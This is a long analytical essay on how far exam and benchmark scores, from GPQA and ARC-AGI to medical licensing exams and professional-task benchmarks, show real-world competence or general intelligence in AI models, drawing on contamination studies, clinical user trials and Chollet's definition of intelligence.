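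OpenAI's o3 scored at expert level on GPQA, but in 2025 it scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. People outside the relevant field had scored only about 34% on GPQA, even with web access. No single scale can fit both results, because on the index's S-curves whoever has the higher capability must score higher on every benchmark. The average person would have to be above o3 because of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and below it because of GPQA's science questions. Describing both people and models takes at least two abilities. One ability could still be enough to rank the models among themselves, if the puzzles were harder for all of them.

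The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, explains that the player has to explore, remember what happened and work out the goal. People can complete all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

That score is not the share of games won. Under the rules in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model's score for a completed level is

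(human baseline's number of actions / model's number of actions)²,

with a cap of 115%. A model that finished every level but took 14 times as many actions as the baseline would score 0.5%, and a person who took twice as many would score 25%. In practice the models were also failing to finish. In July 2026 no leading model had got past the first level of one six-level game on the official leaderboard, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

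OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 by September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Each harness is a program that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

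Part of the original gap came from the test setup. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then completed all six levels of that game. TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at its highest setting in the standard harness. But the harness can't explain the whole rise, because scores in the standard harness also rose among models released in 2026, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for Astra.

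### Separate abilities, one late ability, or aimed training

The o3 result is good evidence that answering science questions and solving unfamiliar puzzles are separable skills, since a system can be excellent at one and very poor at the other. It was not evidence that language models couldn't learn to solve such puzzles. The gap on ARC-AGI-2 mostly closed in under a year and a half, and the model that closed it also scored 96% on GPQA Diamond.

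If models have one general ability and the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles require more of it than other tests do, scores should stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, which is what happened. The gap between Sol and Astra is consistent with this, because the ARC-AGI-3 score squares a model's efficiency and so magnifies small differences. However, training aimed at the test would produce the same curve. ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, which gave developers more than a year to build similar games for practice. Such training does help on earlier versions of the test, where systems that trained on each puzzle as they met it could beat ordinary pre-trained models.

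It seems very likely that developers did some work aimed at the gap, at least on harnesses, since OpenAI has described its own harness. Without the developers' training records, outsiders can't tell how much of the rest came from practice on similar games and how much from general improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize itself cautions that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

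Epoch AI suggests it would be cleaner to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and check whether scores on it follow the first component. But it is hard to tell which benchmarks are unusual when the training data are secret. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, so the published ones may make models look more uneven than they are.

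## What an exam score says about competence at work

A licensing exam samples what a candidate knows, but the licence also covers work the exam never tested, such as examining a patient or recognising that a case needs a specialist. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues that a test score means nothing by itself, and that what matters is the inference a user can make from it.

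Exam scores help predict how well people will do a job because people who have the knowledge being tested usually have the untested skills too. Someone who can answer 200 questions about diagnosis has normally spent years in lecture rooms and on wards, and learned many of the untested skills there. If exam scores and performance at work have a correlation of r among people, a candidate who scores z standard deviations above the average on the exam will, on average, be r·z standard deviations above it at work. For example, if r were 0.5 (an invented value), a candidate two standard deviations above the average on the exam would, on average, be one above it at work.

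The correlation between exam scores and performance at work holds only for candidates like those on whom researchers measured it. A language model can get the same score as a doctor on a medical exam without having met a patient, so the correlation for models might be higher, lower or zero. The only way to find out is to test models on the work itself.

The testing theorist Michael Kane breaks the inference from an exam score to competence at work into four steps. The marks must be right, the candidate must be likely to do as well on another version of the exam, the performance must carry over to the job, and it must be good enough for the decision at hand. Faulty answer keys undermine the first step, and contamination undermines the second. Even a perfectly marked exam with new questions does not establish that the performance carries over to the job.

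### The objection that exams compare people with people

In March 2023, the month OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized them in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. Their first objection was contamination, meaning that test problems may have appeared in the model's training data. Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, which fits its training data ending that month. OpenAI's Codeforces figures used recent problems, so contamination had not inflated them, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the other exam scores were as free of it.

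Models have since done very well on exams written after they were trained, which answers much of the complaint about contamination. The second complaint is that even on a new exam, a model has already seen questions similar to most of those asked, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a student needs. Professional exams, especially the bar exam, also give too much weight to subject knowledge, which models are best at, and too little to practical skills that are hard to test in a standard way. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. They wanted researchers to test models on real tasks and to study professionals who use them.

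Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, makes the same complaint about ordinary benchmarks. He writes that very few people use language models to solve school mathematics problems or answer GPQA's science questions, and that in law the capabilities that would have the most impact are the hardest to measure.

Exam scores can still help someone choose between two models, even if a score doesn't mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. The more useful model only has to score higher, and it may well do so, since models' scores on very different tests tend to rise together. This supports the claim that GPT-4 was more useful than GPT-3.5, but not the claim Narayanan and Kapoor were attacking, that a model at the 90th percentile on the bar exam can practise law as well as a person at the 90th percentile.

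### What people and models find hard

If a model's exam score meant the same as a person's, models and people should at least find the same questions hard. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the January 2026 exams that Spain uses to select doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists for specialist training. The exams had 839 valid four-option questions. The study ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude 4.5 in three sizes, each with a neutral prompt and an expert prompt, for a total of 12 configurations.

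The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort, got 795 questions right, or 94.8%. For 828 of the questions, the team could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of the 12 configurations that did. The last column below gives the rank correlation between these two measures of difficulty.

| Exam | Candidates, average | 12 configurations, average | Correlation of difficulty |
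|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.40 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. All 12 configurations got 81% of the questions right, and those questions are tied, which lowers the correlation even if people and models agree about difficulty. The team therefore simulated models that differ from people only in being better by the same amount on every question. If p is the share of people who answer a question correctly and q is the chance that a model does, then

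ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + Δ,

where Δ is the models' advantage. With Δ = 3 (an invented value), a question that half of the candidates get right becomes one that a model gets right 95% of the time, and a question that 20% of them get right becomes one that a model gets right 83% of the time. The team set Δ so that the simulated models scored as well as the real ones.

The simulated correlation averaged 0.63, and none of the 2,000 simulations gave one as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that every configuration would get right but fewer than half of the candidates would, and there were actually 147. There were no questions that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong, but the simulation predicted that too, so it isn't evidence of a difference.

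When a person scores 94.8%, an examiner can guess which questions they missed and what training they have had. A model with the same score gets a different mix of questions right, so the examiner's other guesses about it are less reliable.

This doesn't mean the models are worse at medicine than their scores suggest. Long division is no harder than short division for a calculator, which is reliable at both. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested no clinical work, and they say their result doesn't rule out every explanation based on a single scale of difficulty. They ran each configuration once, and all 12 came from two companies, though the correlation stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 whichever configurations they included. When a configuration got a question wrong, it chose the most popular wrong answer 64% of the time, about the rate expected if it picked wrong options in the same proportions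 as people did.

### From medical questions to patients

The best evidence on whether exam performance carries over to practice comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in Britain, run between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illnesses. Each participant imagined having the symptoms, named the conditions that might be causing them, and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web), or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine.

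Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models alone chose it 56.3% of the time, so they often named the illness but gave the wrong advice about what to do.

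Bean and colleagues also measured where correct answers got lost. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, down from about 95%, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then dropped about half of the correct suggestions. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A licensing exam doesn't test any of this, because its questions already contain the relevant symptoms.

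The experiment also tested the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on a small scale. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the ten conditions and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. However, the comparison covered only three models of the same generation, and most of the variation was between illnesses, so exam scores might still predict users' results across models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.

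Results also depend on who is using the model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students presumably know which details to give the model and can tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one. But medical training doesn't always help. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

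Doctors also have to decide what information to gather. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models on the hospital records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four conditions, such as appendicitis. In one version of the test, the model received all the examination results at once. In the other, it started with only the patient's account of the illness and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis.

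On 80 cases with all the information supplied, the models' accuracy was 16 to 25 points below that of four hospital doctors, who averaged around 90%. When the models had to request the information themselves, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%, and the other two models that could do the task lost 11 to 13 points. The models often reached a diagnosis before ordering the tests that medical guidelines require. They were also poor at telling whether a laboratory value was below, within or above the normal range printed beside it, which only requires comparing numbers.

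The accuracy figures are out of date. Privacy rules prevented Hager and colleagues from sharing the records with GPT-4 and other models that run on a company's servers, so they tested Llama 2 and models built from it, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. The drop between the two versions of the test is more likely to still matter, because it came from a part of the job that exam questions leave out. How that drop compares with doctors' performance is unknown, because the doctors only worked from complete information. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, finds that newer models are better at suggesting possible diagnoses and describes the overall picture as "neither one of clinical equivalence nor of simple failure".

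### Tests built from professional work

Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks from work that professionals produce, such as reports, spreadsheets and legal memos. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. According to *ShellBench* (2026), GDPval's expert graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

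In GDPval, experts compare a model's work directly with a professional's without knowing which is which. A model whose work they prefer half of the time is level with the professionals on these tasks. But a preference doesn't show how bad the losing work was. A loss counts the same whether the model's memo was slightly duller than the professional's or would have cost the client a lot of money. GDPval's tasks are also clearer than much real work. Expert graders rated 89% of the released tasks as well specified, whereas a lawyer or an accountant often has to find out what the client needs before starting.

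ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, takes a different approach in *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Professionals and researchers wrote 1,346 tasks from their own work in finance, law, education, healthcare and other fields. One asks for a comparison of two defence companies' finances for a credit-rating committee. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints that an answer either meets or misses, each weighted by importance. If w_i is the weight of checkpoint i and x_i is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

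S = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i.

An answer can therefore earn a respectable score while missing something essential. The team tested 14 models on 245 of the tasks.

| Model | Overall | Finance | Law | Engineering and applied science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 73.3% | 65.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 84.7% | 64.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.0% | 71.2% | 56.9% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.7% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
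| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.4% | 63.0% | 48.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2% | 30.3% | 47.3% | 25.5% |

The best score of 66% on *Xpertbench* doesn't mean that models can do two thirds of an expert's job, because the contributors aimed for tasks that the leading models would probably fail and the organisers kept those that models found hard. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started low for the same reason. *Xpertbench* also gives no score for human experts, who would surely miss some checkpoints too. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the answers, using an expert-graded answer as a guide. Its judgments agreed with the experts' 52 percentage points more often than they disagreed, which works out to 76% agreement if every comparison counted as one or the other. Small differences between models' scores therefore mean little.

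These results partly support the idea that exam scores track usefulness across models. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 15 points, and the GPT models improved in order of release. But exam scores didn't predict the order of models from different companies. Gemini 3 Pro was eight points ahead of GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and almost eight points behind it here.

### The Berkeley job tasks

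The hardest of these tests for models is *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley. It consists of projects that experts had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. A typical task might be to take a running cheetah from one video and place it convincingly in a race in another. The model works on a virtual computer with the relevant software installed, and for most tasks a program checks the finished files against the expert's. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The team published about a tenth of them and kept the rest private to make it less likely that models train on them.

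The table shows how often each pairing of model and harness earned full marks on the public tasks.

| Model and harness | Easier tasks (67) | Tasks from every field (55) | Hardest tasks (38) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 35.8% | 18.2% | 0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 33.6% | 19.4% | 0% | 20.5% |
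| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 12.7% | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 13.4% | 3.6% | 0% | 7.2% |

No system passed as many as a quarter of the tasks, including GPT-5.5, which earned A+s and As on most of its law exams at Maryland. Part of this contrast comes from the marking, which counts a task as passed only if everything is right. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 65% on the easier tasks and 11% on the hardest ones. The overall figure also depends on how many hard tasks the team included, and the team put tasks in the hardest group because most systems failed them. The middle group is a better guide because it covers all 55 fields, though with only 55 tasks its results could easily be off by six points either way.

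Sun and colleagues didn't have other specialists attempt the tasks from the same written instructions, so nobody knows what share of them a person would pass. An expert completed each project once, which proves that it's possible, but not that a second expert's files would be close enough to the first one's to pass the program's check.

The team examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and traced about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. It concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of specialist knowledge. Although the models beat specialists on science questions, they often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used specialized software. Written exams rarely test whether someone knows which tools a trade uses or what its finished work looks like.

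### Whether the gap is closing

Within the same harness, Claude's pass rate on the Berkeley tasks rose from 13.2% with Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, to 22.0% with Fable 5, released in June. But a comparison within one harness can mislead, because going from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the pass rate by 17 points in Codex and by less than one point in OpenClaw. Sun and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so their results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do.

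Models also fall well short of professionals on other measures. *DAYJOB* reports a best automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, though that figure may date from the index's launch. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study in which models reached a minimally acceptable standard on about 65% of tasks in late 2025. Their chance of producing work graded "superior" never rose above 50%, however long the task was allowed to take. The apparent size of the gap therefore depends on the standard of work required.

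Small error rates also compound over long tasks. A model that independently gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task correctly 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Workers check and fix their mistakes, and models increasingly do too, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Still, it explains how a model can score 95% on an exam and fail most long tasks, and why its pass rate on those tasks could rise quickly once it makes slightly fewer errors.

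Any such rise may be uneven across professions. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in the American labour market. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on programming, while most jobs and wages are in other fields. Developers improve what they can measure, so models will probably get better at programming sooner than at jobs that few benchmarks cover. Safety has had even less attention, and of the seven sets of professional tasks that *ShellBench* compares, only one tests whether the model avoids causing harm while doing the task.

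## Whether passing many exams is better evidence of general capability than winning one game

Exam scores are an uncertain guide to how well a model will do a particular job. Some writers draw a different conclusion from them. They argue that a system which passes exams in law, medicine and biology must have some general ability, even if it lacks the practical skills of any one profession. They often contrast the exams with chess and Go, where programs beat the best players and remained useless at everything else. The argument has three premises:

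1. One system passed all the exams, and nobody built it for any of them, whereas programmers built each chess or Go program for its game.
2. The exams call on different abilities.
3. A high score shows the same ability in a model as it does in a person.

If all three are true, the rise across exams is much better evidence of general capability than a win at one game.

### Who has made the argument

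In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of GPT-4. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (*How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, 2023), they treated GPT-4's performance on a test of physical reasoning as evidence that it "attains a form of general intelligence".

A year later, in *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024) used exams to estimate how far models had come. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student, basing the last comparison partly on OpenAI's exam table. He called such comparisons "difficult and flawed" but informative, and attributed most of GPT-4's remaining weaknesses to handicaps that developers could remove. He thought another jump of the same size by 2027 was plausible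 and could produce models able to do an AI researcher's work. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists the high-school comparison as the first of his leaps of faith.

Aschenbrenner also wrote that GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high-school students on everything from AP exams to the SAT. OpenAI's table doesn't support "everything", because GPT-4 got a 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams, which put it below the median candidate.

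Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, of the University of California San Diego, made a more careful version of the argument in *Nature* in 2026. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they sorted the evidence into three levels. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They concluded that frontier models had reached the first two levels, and that few people reach the third. Some bad results don't refute this version, because no person is good at everything either.

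### Whether anyone built the models for exams

OpenAI said it did no specific training for the exams GPT-4 took. Unlike a chess program, GPT-4 used the same set of parameters to answer questions on biology, contract law and macroeconomics.

But GPT-4's training could prepare it for exams without anyone intending it to, because the public text that models learn from includes past papers, worked solutions and textbooks. Chess programmers had to aim at chess, while training a model to predict all kinds of text also gives it some exam practice. OpenAI's own check found matches in the training data for many exam questions, so Aschenbrenner's claim that the tests "aren't in the training set" is too strong, although removing those questions changed the scores only slightly.

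*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a stricter standard. It distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developers. A new bar exam may be unfamiliar to the model, but its developers know what bar exams look like and can choose training data accordingly. The paper warns that a benchmark with many tasks has the same weakness as one with a single task if developers know the tasks in advance.

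This concern has grown since GPT-4. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the San Diego scholars, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write that as more money came to depend on benchmarks, developers more often trained models on the benchmarks or on machine-written data that closely resembled them. The premise is therefore most secure for GPT-4, whose results were uneven, and less secure for the models of 2026, which score much higher and whose developers disclose little about their training.

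### How many separate tests thirty exams amount to

All of these exams consist of written questions, nearly all about knowledge that somebody has already recorded. Psychologists call such accumulated knowledge crystallized intelligence, and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes the psychologist Anna Ivanova, who says that people valued a large store of facts more before encyclopedias and the internet.

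A simple calculation shows how much overlap between exams matters. Suppose that n exams have equally variable scores, with variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For independent exams, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent exams that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

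n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation between exams | Effective number, from 30 exams | Most that any number of exams could give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.73 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests across hundreds of models, so thirty exams like theirs would count as fewer than one and a half independent exams. Adding more exams of the same kind would barely raise that number.

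Suppose, for illustration, that one good exam result doubles the odds that a model has some general ability. Thirty independent results would then multiply the odds by about a billion. If the results are correlated and scores follow a bell curve, the evidence grows with the effective number of independent exams, so thirty results would multiply the odds by about 8.5 at a correlation of 0.3 and by about 2.4 at a correlation of 0.8.

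A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the correlation between exams is itself evidence of general ability, if such an ability causes it. Law and chemistry have little subject matter in common, so a model that improves at both at once may well have improved at an ability that underlies them. The average of thirty exams would then measure that ability almost perfectly, since its reliability in classical test theory is r times n_eff, or 0.99 when the correlation r is 0.8.

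If shared training text causes the correlation, the figure of 0.99 would mean that the average very accurately measures how much exam-related text a model has absorbed. Exam scores alone cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict that law and chemistry scores will rise together. Separating them requires tasks on which they predict different results, such as exams on subjects with little public text, or puzzles that require no recorded knowledge. Some models did much worse on both kinds of task, which points to shared text, but the best models have since closed most of the gap on the puzzles.

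Chollet uses physical fitness to explain what a general factor does and doesn't imply. People who run faster also tend to do better at swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, so a single factor, fitness, would account for much of the variation. It wouldn't follow that a very fit person could do any physical task, such as surviving on Venus. These correlations are found in human bodies and need not hold for machines. A motorcycle would win a race at any distance but could not throw a basketball, and thirty written exams are more like thirty races than a mixture of sports.

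The thirty exams do not all measure the same thing, however. If they did, GPT-4 should have done about equally well on each, but it scored at the top of a biology olympiad semifinal and no better than a blind guesser on the AMC 10 mathematics contest. The second premise is therefore partly true, and the breadth of a model's exam results is some evidence of general capability, though much weaker evidence than the number of exams suggests.

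### What a score shows about a machine

People once made the same inference about chess. In 1958 three prominent AI researchers wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", according to IEEE Spectrum. Chollet explains that this seemed reasonable because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which could also have been used to learn many other things. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, without the planning and learning that people use to play chess. Neither the program nor what its builders had learned was useful beyond similar board games.

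A model that passes exams could be a similar case. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that a bar exam measures something real in humans, while for AI "it measures only performance on the test itself". The validity evidence supports the general point, because models whose scores would mark a person as an expert did much worse with real patients' records and on professional projects. But "only" is too strong, because higher exam scores have gone with better work on those projects across generations of models.

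One reason Mitchell gave in 2023 to distrust human exams as tests of machines was contamination, the presence of exam questions in a model's training data. She wrote that OpenAI's search for copied questions would miss near copies. Another was robustness. Examiners assume that a person who answers one question correctly could answer a very similar one, but she found that this did not always hold for models. When she rewrote one of the Wharton questions on which ChatGPT had earned an A+, testing the same concept in different words, it gave an incoherent answer. GPT-4 also failed badly on her variant of the Microsoft researchers' physical reasoning test.

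Her third reason was that models can exploit accidental patterns. One system learned to recognise malignant tumours partly from the rulers in the photographs, because photographs of harmless tumours usually had no ruler. In another test, answer options containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct. Mitchell also described a study in which GPT-4 solved nearly all of 40 tasks that psychologists use to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. Other researchers ran controlled variations of the tasks and concluded that language models relied on "shallow heuristics".

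Her two rewritten questions are anecdotes, and the systematic evidence on exam questions shows a smaller effect. Rewording and shuffling the questions in MMLU-CF lowered GPT-4o's score by only about two points. Later work supports her position better. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, she describes experiments on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become?" When she and Martha Lewis changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, while GPT models did substantially worse.

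Mitchell's group also gave simplified ARC puzzles to o3 and two other reasoning models and asked each to state the rule it had used. When the models answered correctly, the rule they stated was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A correct answer was therefore weaker evidence of the intended reasoning in a model than in a person, though still fairly good evidence.

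She recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from people who study infants and animals, who can't assume that a correct response means what it would mean in a human adult. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hooves. In 1904 official investigators accepted its abilities as real. A psychologist later showed that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when it couldn't see the questioner's face. It had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop.

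Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the same point with pigeons, which can learn to tell photographs with people in them from those without, including new ones, without any wider ability to reason. They accept that general intelligence would presumably bring high benchmark scores, but deny that high scores are sufficient evidence of it. They are right that the scores aren't proof, but the scores can still be evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the scores would be without general ability. If a system without general ability had a 20% chance of passing thirty exams (an invented figure), and one with it would certainly pass, then passing would multiply the odds of general ability by five. If the chance were 80%, passing would multiply them by only 1.25. After Deep Blue, researchers knew that this probability was high for chess. It is still disputed for exams, and this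 is probably the main disagreement between the San Diego scholars and their critics.

### What games measure better

Games have some real advantages as tests. A win needs no grader, and a player's rating has no maximum. Under the rating system used in chess, a player who leads an opponent by D points has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives 0.91 per game, whether the players are beginners or far stronger than any human. A model that already scores 97% on an exam has no room to show another large improvement.

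Opponents in a game can also adapt to a player's weaknesses. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after learning from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Chollet describes how, within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. Exam questions don't change in response to a candidate's weaknesses, so a model with an equally serious gap could keep a high score for years. Games also have no answer key to memorise, and chess has far too many positions to store.

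The contrast in the first premise is also less sharp for newer game programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by one method, playing against itself with no knowledge beyond the rules. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games, but DeepMind later adapted the method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. Still, using the method elsewhere requires turning the problem into a game with exact rules and scores. AlphaZero is general in its training method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, whereas a single trained GPT-4 model took every exam.

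### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet's own proposal is to stop treating skill as a sign of intelligence. He argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data, without making the system any better at learning something new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

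skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts learning the task. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the test differs from practice. It is zero if the simplest program that handles the practice examples also handles the test.

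Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1 (all values are invented). The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 1.5. Chollet's measure multiplies skill by difficulty and divides by the sum of priors and experience, so the task contributes 0.4/0.4 = 1.0 to the first system's score and 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 to the second's. Both systems would get the same mark on an exam, but the first scores four times as high on Chollet's measure.

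This measure doesn't clearly favour exam passers or game players. AlphaZero played far more games than any person could. A language model reads far more text than any student, and if pre-training counts as part of its starting point, it begins a bar exam with a great deal of prior knowledge. Both score high on skill, but the measure divides that skill by a large amount of experience or prior knowledge.

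Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly. He defines priors, experience and difficulty by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given solution, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find that length. His ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. They assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which he thinks people are born with.

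Other writers doubt that Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning covers enough. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while Chollet's may be so tight that it measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet says that his is not the one true definition, and accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if a user only wants the task done. For example, someone who only needs a contract checked has no reason to care how much text the model was trained on.

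### A machine that stores every past paper

Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has encountered and the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and returns that one's response. An exam version would store every past paper and copy the answer to the most similar question.

A machine that had only memorised the public question banks could pass the American reactor operator exam without understanding reactors, because 40 questions on each paper came straight from those banks and 40 correct answers were exactly enough to pass. Random guesses on the rest would bring its average score to about 85%. Under Chollet's definition, answering those 40 questions shows no intelligence, because their generalisation difficulty is zero.

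Copying would be much less useful on an exam with new questions. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A by 2029. GPT-4 got one two months later, according to Aschenbrenner. Caplan thought it very unlikely that luck or undisclosed training data explained the A, but to check, he gave GPT-4 the exam for a new course, which had no earlier papers. It got the highest mark in the class, he reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. That was one exam in one course, but later results on new Japanese university entrance papers are similar evidence on a larger scale. They include full solutions to Tokyo's new mathematics problems, which a machine that only copied stored answers could not have written.

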